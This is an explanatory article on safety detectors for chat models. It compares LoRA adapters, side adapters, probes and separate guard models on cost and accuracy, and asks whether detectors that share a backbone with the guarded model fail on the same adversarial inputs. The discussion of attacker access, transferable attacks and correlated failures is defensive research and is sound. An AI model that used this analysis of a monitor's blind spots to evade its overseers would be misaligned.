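# Do adapter-based detectors inherit the weaknesses of the models they guard?

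## Detectors built by adapting a language model

A chat model is a language model that answers whatever a user types. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help breaking into someone else's computers. Many developers also add a detector, which is a classifier that scores a prompt or an answer as harmful or harmless so that the service can block it or pass it on for a closer look. Papers also call detectors guard models or guardrails, and the model a detector checks is the guarded model. Developers can build a detector with little computation by training a small addition to an existing language model, often the guarded model itself. Reusing the guarded model saves memory or computing time, but the two then share most of their parts, so an input that defeats one might tend to defeat the other.

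### Why a model that refuses gets a detector as well

Refusal training is known to be weak against adversarial inputs, which someone has altered on purpose to make a model give the wrong result. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which describes Google DeepMind's work on detectors for its Gemini models, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) start from the view that current training methods are not robust enough to be the whole defence. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of attacks on the company's Claude model succeeded without detectors, compared with 4.4% with its first generation of detectors. Both figures are shares of deliberate attacks, so they do not measure how often an ordinary user gets a harmful answer.

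Detectors are also easier to maintain than safety training. When someone finds a new way around a model's refusals, a developer who relies on training alone has to retrain and redeploy the entire model. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple (2025) make this point in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*. They add that safety training changes a model's behaviour on every input, even harmless ones, and often makes it somewhat worse at its other work. A developer can replace a detector without retraining the model. However, detectors require extra computing and raise some false alarms. Anthropic reports that its first detectors increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

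A detector can check the prompt before it reaches the guarded model, or check the model's answer. Checking the prompt lets the service stop before it generates anything, while checking the answer catches harm that appears only there. Services usually display text as the model generates it, so a detector that checks answers has to work on unfinished ones. Some detectors check both. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for financial, medical and legal content that rates the prompt and, when given the answer too, rates both. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic switched to a detector that scores each stretch of the answer together with the prompt, because an answer can look harmless on its own but be harmful as a reply to the prompt.

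The position also affects how much work a detector can share with the guarded model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, considered only prompts partly for this reason. A prompt detector needs only the text that the guarded model must process anyway, and prompts make up the vast majority of the text the system handles.

### The parts of a language model

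A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. The embeddings then go through a stack of layers, typically dozens. Each layer takes one list of numbers per token and produces a new one, mixing in information from earlier tokens. These intermediate lists are called activations. An output head then turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token that could come next.

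A model's weights are the numbers, mostly arranged in matrices, that determine what each layer does. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes anew each time it processes a text. A detector can have the guarded model's weights without using its activations, and this is the main difference between the designs below.

*LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança et al., 2024) writes a language model's computation as h(f(φ(x))), where x is the text as tokens, φ the embedding, f the stack of layers and h the output head. Developers can turn the model into a detector by replacing h with a new head that outputs a harmfulness score instead of next-token scores. The pretrained network beneath the head is called the backbone. A new head alone may not be enough, so developers usually let training change part of the backbone's computation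 as well.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

The direct method is full fine-tuning, which trains the model further and may change all of the backbone's weights. It produces a second complete model and needs far more memory than running the model does, because the usual training algorithms keep running averages for every weight they adjust. An adapter avoids most of this because the backbone's weights stay frozen and training adjusts only a small set of added weights.

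The adapter that matters most here is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. In the notation of Elesedy and colleagues, it replaces a weight matrix W by

W + (α/r)AB

where W has m rows and n columns and stays frozen, A has m rows and r columns, and B has r rows and n columns. The number r is the rank, and a developer picks it to be much smaller than m or n. The constant α sets how strongly the addition counts. When activations arrive at the matrix, B squeezes them down to r numbers and A expands these to full length again, and the result goes on top of what W would have given anyway. Whatever the adapter adds to the output of that matrix is therefore a mixture of at most r fixed directions. Training usually starts with B at zero, so that at the outset the adapted network computes exactly what the original did.

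A low-rank adapter has far fewer weights than the matrix it adapts. A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size, has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-32 adapter for it has 32 × (4096 + 4096) = 262,144, one sixty-fourth as many. At rank 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), it has 65,536. Over a whole model the share is usually smaller still, because developers adapt only some of the matrices. Elesedy and colleagues used rank 32 with α at 64, and adapted only some of the matrices in the attention part of each layer, which moves information between tokens.

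Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. At rank 4, the file stored for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The adapted model still needs the 350-gigabyte backbone to run, so LoRA reduces the memory needed to train a detector and the storage needed for each one, but not the memory needed to run it.

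After training, a developer can add (α/r)AB to W, and the adapted model then runs exactly as fast as the original. But the merged network is a detector and can no longer serve as a chat model. A developer who wants to use one copy of the backbone for both has to keep the adapter separate.

### Five designs and what they share

The most conventional design is a separate model tuned with LoRA. Krishna and colleagues built one as a baseline, from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that served as the guarded model in their experiments. It doubled the computing, because the second model has to process the entire text again. Such a detector and the guarded model start from the same pretrained network, and their weights differ by what training added. A separate detector can also use any other backbone. Choi and colleagues retrained ExpGuard on a different backbone as a check and found similar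 results. Detectors can also be more loosely related to the guarded model. The smaller standalone detectors that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used for comparison had their own weights but came from the same model family as the guarded model and had learned from the same mix of data.

LoRA-Guard, designed by Elesedy and colleagues, keeps a single backbone in memory and switches an adapter on and off. The system works as a detector when the adapter is on and the detector's output head is in place, and turning the adapter off and restoring the ordinary head gives back exactly the original chat model. The design is meant for phones and other devices that cannot hold two large models. It saves memory, but the detector cannot reuse what the chat model has already computed, because an active adapter changes the activations from the first adapted layer upwards. Krishna and colleagues give this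 as the reason their separate LoRA detector needed its own full run, and the same reasoning applies when the detector and the chat model share a backbone.

A side adapter is a small network that runs beside the backbone and takes in its activations without changing them. The most elaborate version that Krishna and colleagues tried is a shrunken copy of the backbone, with 25 million parameters and layers a sixteenth as wide. It receives the backbone's activations at every layer. Before the safety training, they trained it to imitate the backbone. All of this added less than 1% to the computing.

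The simplest detector is a linear probe, a linear classifier on the guarded model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a trained weight, sums the products, adds a trained constant and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. For activations of length 4,096, the probe has 4,097 trained parameters. It can work only if the guarded model already represents harmful and harmless text differently, which it evidently does to a useful degree. Since every token has its own activations, a probe also needs a rule for combining scores across tokens, and the choice of rule matters a good deal, as the figures further down show. Some probes are much larger. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) trains 35 million parameters on top of the guarded model's activations, still far fewer than the several billion in a separate guard model.

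A retrained final layer is a middle option between a probe and a separate model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues ran the guarded model as usual up to its last layer, then branched off into a copy of that layer retrained for detection. They appended a short question to the prompt, which the branch completed with "harmful" or "not". They also tried longer branches, up to half of the model's layers, which share less of the guarded model's computation and require more of their own.

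| Design | Weights it shares with the guarded model | Activations it shares | What has to run in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model tuned with LoRA | None in use; common ancestry if both come from one backbone | None | A whole second model; 100% more computing at equal size |
| LoRA adapter switched on and off | The whole frozen backbone | None beyond the embeddings and any layers below the first adapter | A second pass through the backbone |
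| Side adapter | The whole backbone, by way of its activations | Those of every layer it takes in | The side network; under 1% in the tests of Krishna and colleagues |
| Linear probe | The backbone up to the layer it uses | Those of one layer or a few | A weighted sum per token; about 0.1% |
| Retrained final layer | All layers but the last | Everything below the last layer | One layer and the appended question; about 4% |

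The last two percentages are illustrative values from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who could not publish the true figures for commercial reasons. Most of the 4% probably comes from the appended question, since they give 3% for a probe that uses the same question.

Probes take the least compute to run and are also the detectors most closely tied to the guarded model. A probe processes text only through the guarded model's activations, whereas a LoRA detector runs the text through altered weights and produces its own activations. This closer tie does not necessarily mean that probes suffer more from inheritance, the extra weakness that a detector has because it shares a backbone with the guarded model. Anthropic's publications differ on this point. Anthropic claims in its post that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. Cunningham,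 Peng and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are integrated into the model under attack. Neither publication includes a test that isolates the effect.

### How to score a detector

A detector outputs a score and flags an item when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it passes as harmless. (Many papers report recall, which is one minus the miss rate.) The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the miss rate, so either rate means little without the other.

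Kramár and colleagues tested two linear probes, both trained on the average over a prompt's tokens, on very long prompts that consisted mostly of computer code. One also averaged over all tokens when in use. It flagged only 0.5% of the harmless prompts but missed 99.1% of the harmful ones, because a short harmful request hardly changes the average of a very long text. The other used the highest value of a running average. It missed 1.7% of the harmful prompts and flagged 13.6% of the harmless ones.

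For a public service, the false positive rate is usually the tighter constraint. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that misses nothing but has a false positive rate of 1% will flag about a hundred harmless prompts for each harmful one. Developers choose their thresholds accordingly. Kramár and colleagues weighted false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, though they were much more lenient about false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. In several of their tests, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of user chats.

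Researchers usually compare detectors across all possible thresholds by plotting the share of harmful items caught against the false positive rate and measuring the area under the curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. Half of the curve's width covers false positive rates above 50%, which no service would accept, so a detector can have a large area and still perform poorly at acceptable rates. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore measure only the area between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

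Elesedy and colleagues report the area under a different curve, which plots precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against recall. On this measure, random guessing scores the share of test items that are harmful, so values from different test sets are not comparable. The F1 score, common on public benchmarks, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a single threshold.

Deliberate attacks are measured by the attack success rate, the share of adversarial inputs that achieve their aim. Each report of this rate needs to state the aim, which may be to get past the detector, to get a harmful answer out of the guarded model, or, for an attack on the complete system, to do both. Altering a harmful prompt can make it harmless, in which case a detector that passes it has made no mistake and the attack should not be counted as a success. Kramár and colleagues addressed this in one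 of their test sets by having an automatic rater confirm that the guarded model's answer to the altered prompt was harmful.

### What the attacker knows

An attack success rate also depends on the attacker's access to the target model. An attacker with full, or white-box, access has the weights and can compute how each change to an input moves the score. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Elesedy and colleagues also mention grey-box attacks, which use the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. An attacker with no useful access to the target may instead build adversarial inputs against a related model and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also work against a model they were not built for.

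These levels of access are harder to separate for adapter-based detectors. Elesedy and colleagues trained theirs on three Llama chat models whose weights anyone can download. An attacker without the adapter would still have the backbone, which contains nearly all of the detector's weights. If the detector runs on a phone, as they intend, the adapter is on the device too, so full access is a realistic assumption.

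In an adaptive test, the attacker knows what the defence is and targets it, with or without access to its weights. Many published robustness figures come from weaker tests. Choi and colleagues tested ExpGuard on adversarial prompts made to attack another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which measures how well those attacks transfer to ExpGuard. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues collected attack prompts from people who were attacking newer Claude models behind other detectors, and who had no access to the probes or knowledge of them. A low miss rate on such prompts is encouraging, but it is closer to an ordinary accuracy figure than to a measure of robustness against attackers who target the detector.

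## Benchmark comparisons of cost and accuracy

A detector's efficiency depends on how many parameters must be trained, how long training takes, how much memory the detector occupies while the service runs, and how much computation it needs to check each item. Papers often report one of these measures and describe the detector as efficient in general, but a detector can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a LoRA adapter may have a thousandth of the backbone's parameters and still need a full pass through the backbone for each item. A side adapter that adds almost no computation may need days of preparatory training.

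### LoRA-Guard

The LoRA-Guard experiments of 2024 show a large saving in one of these costs and none in another. Elesedy and colleagues attached rank-32 adapters to three frozen Llama chat models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The adapters act on the matrices that compute queries and keys, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the 8-billion model, each layer needs 262,144 adapter weights for the query matrix, as in the earlier example, and 163,840 for the narrower key matrix. The total over 32 layers is about 13.6 million, which the paper rounds to 10 million. The adapters have about 3 million weights for the 1-billion model and 9 million for the 3-billion model.

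LoRA-Guard was compared with Llama Guard 3, Meta's standalone detector, which comes in sizes of 1 and 8 billion parameters. At two bytes per weight, the larger version takes up about 16 gigabytes and the largest LoRA-Guard adapter about 27 megabytes.

BeaverTails-30k contains about 30,000 prompts with answers from an early chat model, which crowdworkers labelled under 14 categories of harm. Elesedy and colleagues trained each detector three times on 24,672 of these prompt-answer pairs, tested it on 3,021, and reported the median result. The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter backbone on this test set and two from other sources.

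| Test set | Detector | Area under precision-recall curve | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-30k | LoRA-Guard | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| BeaverTails-30k | New output head only, no adapter | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| BeaverTails-30k | Llama Guard 3 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI Moderation | LoRA-Guard | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
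| ToxicChat | LoRA-Guard | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| ToxicChat | Llama Guard 3 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

On BeaverTails, LoRA-Guard caught far more of the harmful items than Llama Guard 3 but also flagged five times as many of the harmless ones. Part of this difference comes from the thresholds, although LoRA-Guard also had a larger area under the curve. But LoRA-Guard was trained on thousands of examples labelled by the same crowdworkers as the test items, while Llama Guard 3 was not trained on the dataset (although Elesedy and colleagues warn that its training data may overlap with the test items). A fairer comparison is with an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 2 fully fine-tuned on BeaverTails, which Elesedy and colleagues describe as on a par with LoRA-Guard. The data splits differed, so this comparison is loose, but it suggests that training only the adapter lost little accuracy.

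The published rates imply that about 58% of the BeaverTails test items are harmful, a far higher share than a public service would receive. If only one item in 100 were harmful, about one in 18 LoRA-Guard alarms would be correct at this threshold, compared with about one in seven for Llama Guard 3.

Results on the other two datasets are weaker. On OpenAI's moderation set, whose prompts are labelled under a different list of categories, Llama Guard 3 was better on every measure. Elesedy and colleagues think LoRA-Guard raised so many false alarms because BeaverTails sets a low bar for calling something harmful. The figures for this set call for some caution, because LoRA-Guard's precision, recall and false positive rate imply that about 82% of the items are harmful, while Llama Guard 3's imply about 61%, and both cannot be true of the same test set. Both detectors did poorly on ToxicChat, a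 set of real users' conversations with a public chatbot, of which only around 7% are harmful. OpenAI's moderation service did much better there, with an area of 0.63.

The ablation in the table's second row is probably the paper's most informative experiment. Elesedy and colleagues left out the adapters and trained only a new output head, with about 57,000 parameters, on the frozen chat model. It ranked items nearly as well as LoRA-Guard. Adding the adapters halved the false positive rate at the default threshold but slightly lowered recall. So most of the information needed for detection was already present in the chat model's final activations, and the adapters refined it. An output head alone is a kind of linear probe and, unlike the adapters, in principle needs no second pass.

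Some training seems necessary. When Elesedy and colleagues asked the unmodified 8-billion-parameter model whether an exchange described harmful behaviour, it flagged 77% of the harmful items and 71% of the harmless ones.

### Side adapters and the cost of a second pass

Krishna and colleagues compared a detector that changes the backbone's activations with one that only takes them as input, a comparison the LoRA-Guard paper did not make. The guarded model was always Qwen2.5 7B. ToxiGen tests for implicit hate speech, AEGIS2.0 for harmful prompts and BeaverTails for harmful answers. Summedits tests whether a summary contradicts its source document, which is closer to fact-checking than to moderation. Scores are the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of harmful items caught against the false positive rate.

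| Detector | Added computation | ToxiGen | AEGIS2.0 | BeaverTails | Summedits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model, 25 million parameters | under 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe | under 1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Side adapter, narrow layers | under 1% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Side adapter, shrunken backbone | under 1% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Separate 7-billion model tuned with LoRA | 100% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

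The more elaborate side adapter scored higher than the LoRA-tuned model on three datasets and 0.01 lower on the fourth. Gaps of this size do not mean much, especially on ToxiGen, where the test set has only 452 items. Krishna and colleagues are wary of claiming that side adapters are better. They were surprised that their 7-billion-parameter detector did hardly any better than the 25-million-parameter one on AEGIS2.0 and BeaverTails, and they say they may not have found the right training settings for the larger detector. The safer conclusion is that the side adapter was competitive with the LoRA-tuned model while using a small fraction of the computation.

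How much a detector gains from the backbone's activations depends on the task. The small separate model is the same size as the shrunken side network and had similar preparatory training, so the main difference is access to those activations. The side network scored 0.03 higher on AEGIS2.0 and BeaverTails, and 0.27 higher on Summedits, where the detector has to compare two texts in detail. The abstract of the later conference version by Krishna and colleagues reports a largest relative gain of 53% over a separate model of similar size, compared with 44% from the figures above.

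The figure in the bottom row is 100% because a network with an ordinary LoRA adapter has to process the whole text again. In each attention layer, a language model computes a key and a value for every token, which it uses when processing later tokens. A service stores these in a key-value cache so that it can generate the next token without reprocessing the whole text. An ordinary LoRA adapter changes the backbone's activations, so the adapted network would have computed different keys and values and cannot reuse the cached ones.

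Krishna and colleagues measured 7.17 trillion arithmetic operations for 500 tokens in the Qwen2.5 model, so an exchange of 1,000 tokens, prompt and answer together, takes a little over 14.3 trillion. The guarded model does this work with or without a detector. A LoRA detector of the same size needs another 14.3 trillion operations to process the same tokens. This figure is the same whether the detector is a second complete model or an adapter that the service switches on in the existing one, but the memory differs. A second copy of 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, while an adapter takes some tens of megabytes. The shrunken side network adds 0.84% at this length, or about 0.12 trillion operations. Anthropic's retrained final layer adds about 4%, which is also far less than a second pass.

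A LoRA detector saves memory and training but not computation per item. This is easy to miss in headline claims such as LoRA-Guard's "100-1000x fewer guardrail parameters".

Doubling the computation does not double the waiting time, because a model can process existing text in parallel but has to generate an answer one token at a time. In *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, Rajput (2026) timed a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a LoRA adapter. It processed about 2,000 tokens in 100 milliseconds but took almost three seconds to answer an arithmetic problem in at most 160 tokens. If a service checks each answer once, after the model has finished it, a single user will hardly notice the second pass, though the operator of a busy service still has to buy the extra computation. A detector that must check text while users are already reading it faces a harder requirement, because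 it has to keep pace with the generation.

The designs rank differently again on training time. Krishna and colleagues needed two to three hours to train most detectors on a given dataset, but the shrunken side network also required one and a half to two days of preparatory training on eight A100 GPUs. LoRA needs no such preparation because it starts from the full backbone, but its training must backpropagate through the backbone's full depth, which a side adapter avoids.

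### Adapters that reuse the cache

An ordinary adapter cannot reuse the model's cache because it is active from the first token. An activated LoRA adapter stays off until a particular marker appears in the text, and changes the weights only for the tokens after it. In a chat model, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so those computed before the marker are the same as the unmodified model's. The adapter can therefore reuse them and process only the marker and the tokens after it.

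In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used activated LoRA adapters on IBM's Granite models. After the model answered, one adapter identified which of six kinds of harm the answer contained, and another rewrote the answer accordingly. In five-turn conversations, the delay before the first output token grew with conversation length for ordinary LoRA but stayed constant for activated LoRA.

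The classifying adapter reached F1 scores above 80% on three datasets, even with the 2-billion-parameter Granite model. The datasets consisted of answers that earlier labels had marked as unsafe, so the test mainly measured how well the adapter identified the kind of harm, and gives little idea of how often it would flag harmless text. The categories also came from another detector, Granite Guardian, so a high score partly reflects agreement with that detector. Campbell and colleagues also point out that the saving disappears if the adapter checks text from a different model, because there is then no matching cache. The detector must therefore share its backbone with the guarded model to get the full saving.

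An activated adapter and its base model can share stored results only if the serving software supports it. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes changes that add this support to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. By default, vLLM labels each block of stored results with the adapter that produced it, so that no adapter uses another's results by mistake. With the changes, an activated adapter and the base model can use each other's blocks wherever the text matches.

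An ordinary LoRA adapter can also use the base model's cache, although the two do not quite match. Rajput tried this with adapters for question answering and arithmetic. On prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the delay before the first token fell from 486 to 30 milliseconds, not counting the time the base model took to fill the cache. A detector would not have to count that time either, since the guarded model has already filled the cache. Accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell from 54.4% to 49.8%, but by only 0.8 points when Rajput repeated the experiment with a second trained adapter. On questions about documents, the F1 score fell by 4.5 to 6.6 points at the longer lengths and not at all at 700 tokens. Neither task involves safety, and a detector might lose more accuracy.

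In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) trained a safety adapter to work from the guarded model's cache. Their system, ToRA, checks every token as the model generates it. The lower 14 of the model's 28 layers run once. The computation then splits into two paths, an unchanged one that produces the next token and one with rank-8 adapters that produces a harmfulness score. For all earlier tokens, the detector's path uses the guarded model's stored keys and values. It computes its own only for the current token and then discards them, so it needs no separate cache.

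The second path repeats the arithmetic of about half the layers, which would normally add considerable time. But when a model serves a single user, the processor spends most of its time fetching weights from memory and has arithmetic capacity to spare. ToRA fetches each shared weight once and uses it for both paths. In the comparison below, the guarded model was Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. The alternatives were Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate detector of the same size that also checks token by token, and SingProbe, a probe on three of the guarded model's layers.

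| | Separate detector | Probe | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on answers, eight benchmarks | 80.4 | 77.6 | 81.4 |
| Average F1 on prompts, nine benchmarks | 84.6 | 83.0 | 86.3 |
| Unsafe answers caught, threshold set for 5% false alarms | 84.7% | 71.8% | 83.6% |
| Unsafe answers caught, threshold set for 1% false alarms | 61.0% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| Added time per token, at about 2,000 tokens | 85.9% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
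| Added memory, at about 8,000 tokens (MiB) | 2,049 | 6.3 | 9.3 |

This is the best evidence so far that an adapter can share nearly everything with the guarded model and still match a separate detector on benchmarks. The comparison favours ToRA in a few ways. Zibakhsh and colleagues chose its threshold on validation data but left the other two at their published settings, and ToRA was trained on the training sets of several of the benchmarks. On benchmarks it had not been trained on, ToRA still scored higher than the separate detector, by 2.7 points for answers and 0.9 for prompts. ToRA was also trained on the separate detector's labels for where harmful content begins in an answer.

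The low added time applies to a local machine serving one user at a time. A server that handles many requests together has much less idle arithmetic capacity, so its overhead would probably be larger, but Zibakhsh and colleagues did not measure it. They also tested only one very small model. In the row for 1% false alarms, the setting closest to what a public service would need, all three detectors missed at least 39% of the unsafe answers.

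### Moderation from activations alone

If a bare output head does nearly as well as an adapter, a better way of using the activations might make the adapter unnecessary. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, tried this for prompts. They ran labelled prompts through a frozen chat model and recorded the activations of the last token at every layer. For each layer they computed two prototypes, which are simply the average activations of the harmful and of the harmless prompts. A new prompt counts as harmful at that layer to the extent that its activations h lie closer to the harmful prototype. The distance to a prototype μ is

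d(h, μ) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is the Mahalanobis distance, in which a difference counts for less along directions where activations vary a lot anyway. A weighted sum then combines the scores from the different layers, and a penalty in training sets many of the weights to zero, so that only the informative layers contribute.

This is closer to a linear probe than it looks. In the standard form of the method, one compares squared distances. Both prototypes use the same Σ, so the terms that are quadratic in h cancel, and what remains is

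d(h, μ₀)² − d(h, μ₁)² = 2(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant

with μ₁ for the harmful prototype and μ₀ for the harmless one. That is a weighted sum of the activations, as in a linear probe, except that the weights come from a formula and need no gradient training. This explains why the method is so cheap. Chrabąszcz and colleagues put its computation below 0.001% of what the model needs to process the prompt, and the storage at about 24 kilobytes per prototype. It also reached competitive accuracy with as few as 1,000 labelled prompts.

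On eight benchmarks, the average F1 score was 90.2% with OLMo2 as the backbone, 88.3% with Llama, 87.6% with Mistral and 86.0% with Qwen3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best standalone detector in the comparison, WildGuard, scored 88.9%, and Llama Guard 3 scored 79.6%. With Llama, switching from ordinary to Mahalanobis distance on the last layer raised the score from 77.2% to 86.3%, and using several layers raised it to 88.3%.

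The spread of about four points between backbones bears on inheritance because the recipe and training data were the same each time. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also compared chat models with the pretrained models they were built from. Prototypes from the pretrained models worked adequately on prompts similar to the training data but generalized less well to other datasets. A detector of this kind is evidently limited by how well its backbone represents harm, as Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge.

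*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* reports similar accuracy from trained probes that combine all tokens and all layers. The simplest version averages the activations or takes their maximum. The second, with about 100,000 parameters, learns which tokens and layers to weight more heavily. The third, with 35 million parameters, uses small attention layers of its own. On WildGuardMix, a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes disguised requests, the three versions scored 82.8%, 86.0% and 88.6% respectively with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 88.9%.

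The same study measured time and memory directly, using prompts from ToxicChat and generating a single token of output. The Llama model alone took 26 milliseconds per prompt. Adding the learned weighting raised this to 31 milliseconds, and adding the largest probe raised it to 40. Running WildGuard first took 100 milliseconds, and running Llama Guard 3 first took 123. Peak memory was 7.0 gigabytes with the largest probe and 22.8 with Llama Guard 3. The largest probe added about half to the processing time although it has barely 1% as many parameters as the model, so parameter count is again a poor guide to the other resources a detector uses. The proportion of time added would be smaller in a real service, because generating a full answer takes much longer than generating one token.

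### Benchmarks and deliberate attack

On these benchmarks, detectors that share most of their parts with the guarded model do about as well as separate ones. This does not show that they are equally hard to attack, because a benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of items, and any adversarial prompts among those items were written to attack other models.

Even without an attacker, scores can change considerably with the training data. The largest probe in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* scored 84.5% on ToxicChat when trained on ToxicChat, but 72.9% when trained on WildGuardMix. That 11.6-point drop is several times larger than most gaps between designs in this section. The paper warns that probes may fail silently on new kinds of harm or new ways of disguising a request, and that they inherit gaps in the backbone's representations. It did not test either point under attack.

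Benchmarks also score the detector on its own, but a harmful answer gets through only when the detector and the guarded model fail on the same input. An experiment by Chrabąszcz and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how often that happens. They ran the harmful prompts from the WildGuardMix test set through four chat models, with and without their detector, and counted harmful answers. OLMo2 gave harmful answers to 20.8% of the prompts without the detector and 14.6% with it, so about 70% of the prompts that got a harmful answer from the model also passed the detector. Across all harmful prompts, the detector missed a much smaller share, at most about 21%, based on its F1 score of 88.5% on the same test set and assuming both experiments used the same threshold.

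The pattern is weaker for the other models. The detector let through about 43% of the prompts that succeeded against Llama, 36% for Qwen3 and 20% for Mistral. It could have missed at most 21% to 24% of all harmful prompts, depending on the model. Mistral answered 78% of the harmful prompts, so the detector's miss rate on those prompts could not differ much from its overall miss rate.

The failures of model and detector clearly overlap, at least for the models that refuse more often. This does not establish inheritance, because some prompts disguise their purpose well enough that any classifier would struggle with them. Separating the two explanations would require testing an equally accurate detector with an unrelated backbone on the same prompts to see whether the overlap shrinks, and the experiment included no such detector. The experiment also used a fixed list of prompts, while an attacker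 can keep altering a prompt until one version gets past both the model and the detector. The share of listed prompts that got past both gives little idea of how long that would take.

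## What inheriting a weakness means, and what theory predicts

A guarded model and its detector may fail on the same prompts, as OLMo2 and its detector often did, for several reasons. The detector may be weak and miss harmful prompts of every kind. It may be good on average but tend to fail on the same inputs as the guarded model, perhaps because those inputs would fool almost any classifier. Or the two may fail together because they share a backbone. Inheritance is only the extra weakness that comes from the shared backbone. Moving the detector to an unrelated backbone might remove that weakness, but it would not fix poor training or make well-disguised prompts easy to recognise.

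### Joint failure

An attack gets a harmful answer to the user when the model produces one and the detector lets it pass:

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(detector misses, given that the model fails)

This holds whether or not the failures are independent. Mistakes usually come from replacing the last factor, which is a conditional rate, with a published miss rate, which is an average over all the harmful items in a test set.

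In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 attacks defeat the model, and a detector misses 100 of the 1,000, or 10%. If the failures are independent, 20 attacks get past both. In the worst case, all 100 attacks that the detector misses also defeat the model, so 100 get past both. The detector then misses 50% of the attacks that defeat the model, although its overall miss rate is still 10%.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied a similar problem in hiring, where an applicant may fail every company's screening software because the programs have parts in common. They divide the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independence would give. For a model and its detector, the ratio is

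H = P(both fail) / [P(model fails) × P(detector misses)]

H equals 1 for independent failures and 5 in the worst case above. The division separates overlap from accuracy, since two weak systems will often fail together by chance. For OLMo2, whose detector missed about 70% of the successful prompts but at most 21% of all harmful ones, H is roughly 3.3 or more.

The overlap between the detector's failures and the model's can matter more than the detector's accuracy. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together in one case in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the safeguards add nothing. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a safeguard with unusual failures to a more reliable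 one that fails when the others do. In the example with 1,000 attacks, a detector that misses 20% of them independently of the model would let 40 through. The detector with the 10% miss rate misses half as many attacks overall, but in the worst case it lets 100 through.

### Shared errors without a shared backbone

A high H does not establish inheritance, because language models make similar mistakes even when they have no known connection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a regression, a shared base architecture added 7.6 percentage points to the agreement and a shared developer added 6.6, so most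 of the agreement beyond chance was present without either. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong.

Models that share only an architecture are less closely related than models that share a backbone, so the 7.6 points don't estimate inheritance. They do suggest that relatedness may have a modest effect compared with everything else that makes models err alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports something similar for forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper offers overlapping training data as one possible explanation.

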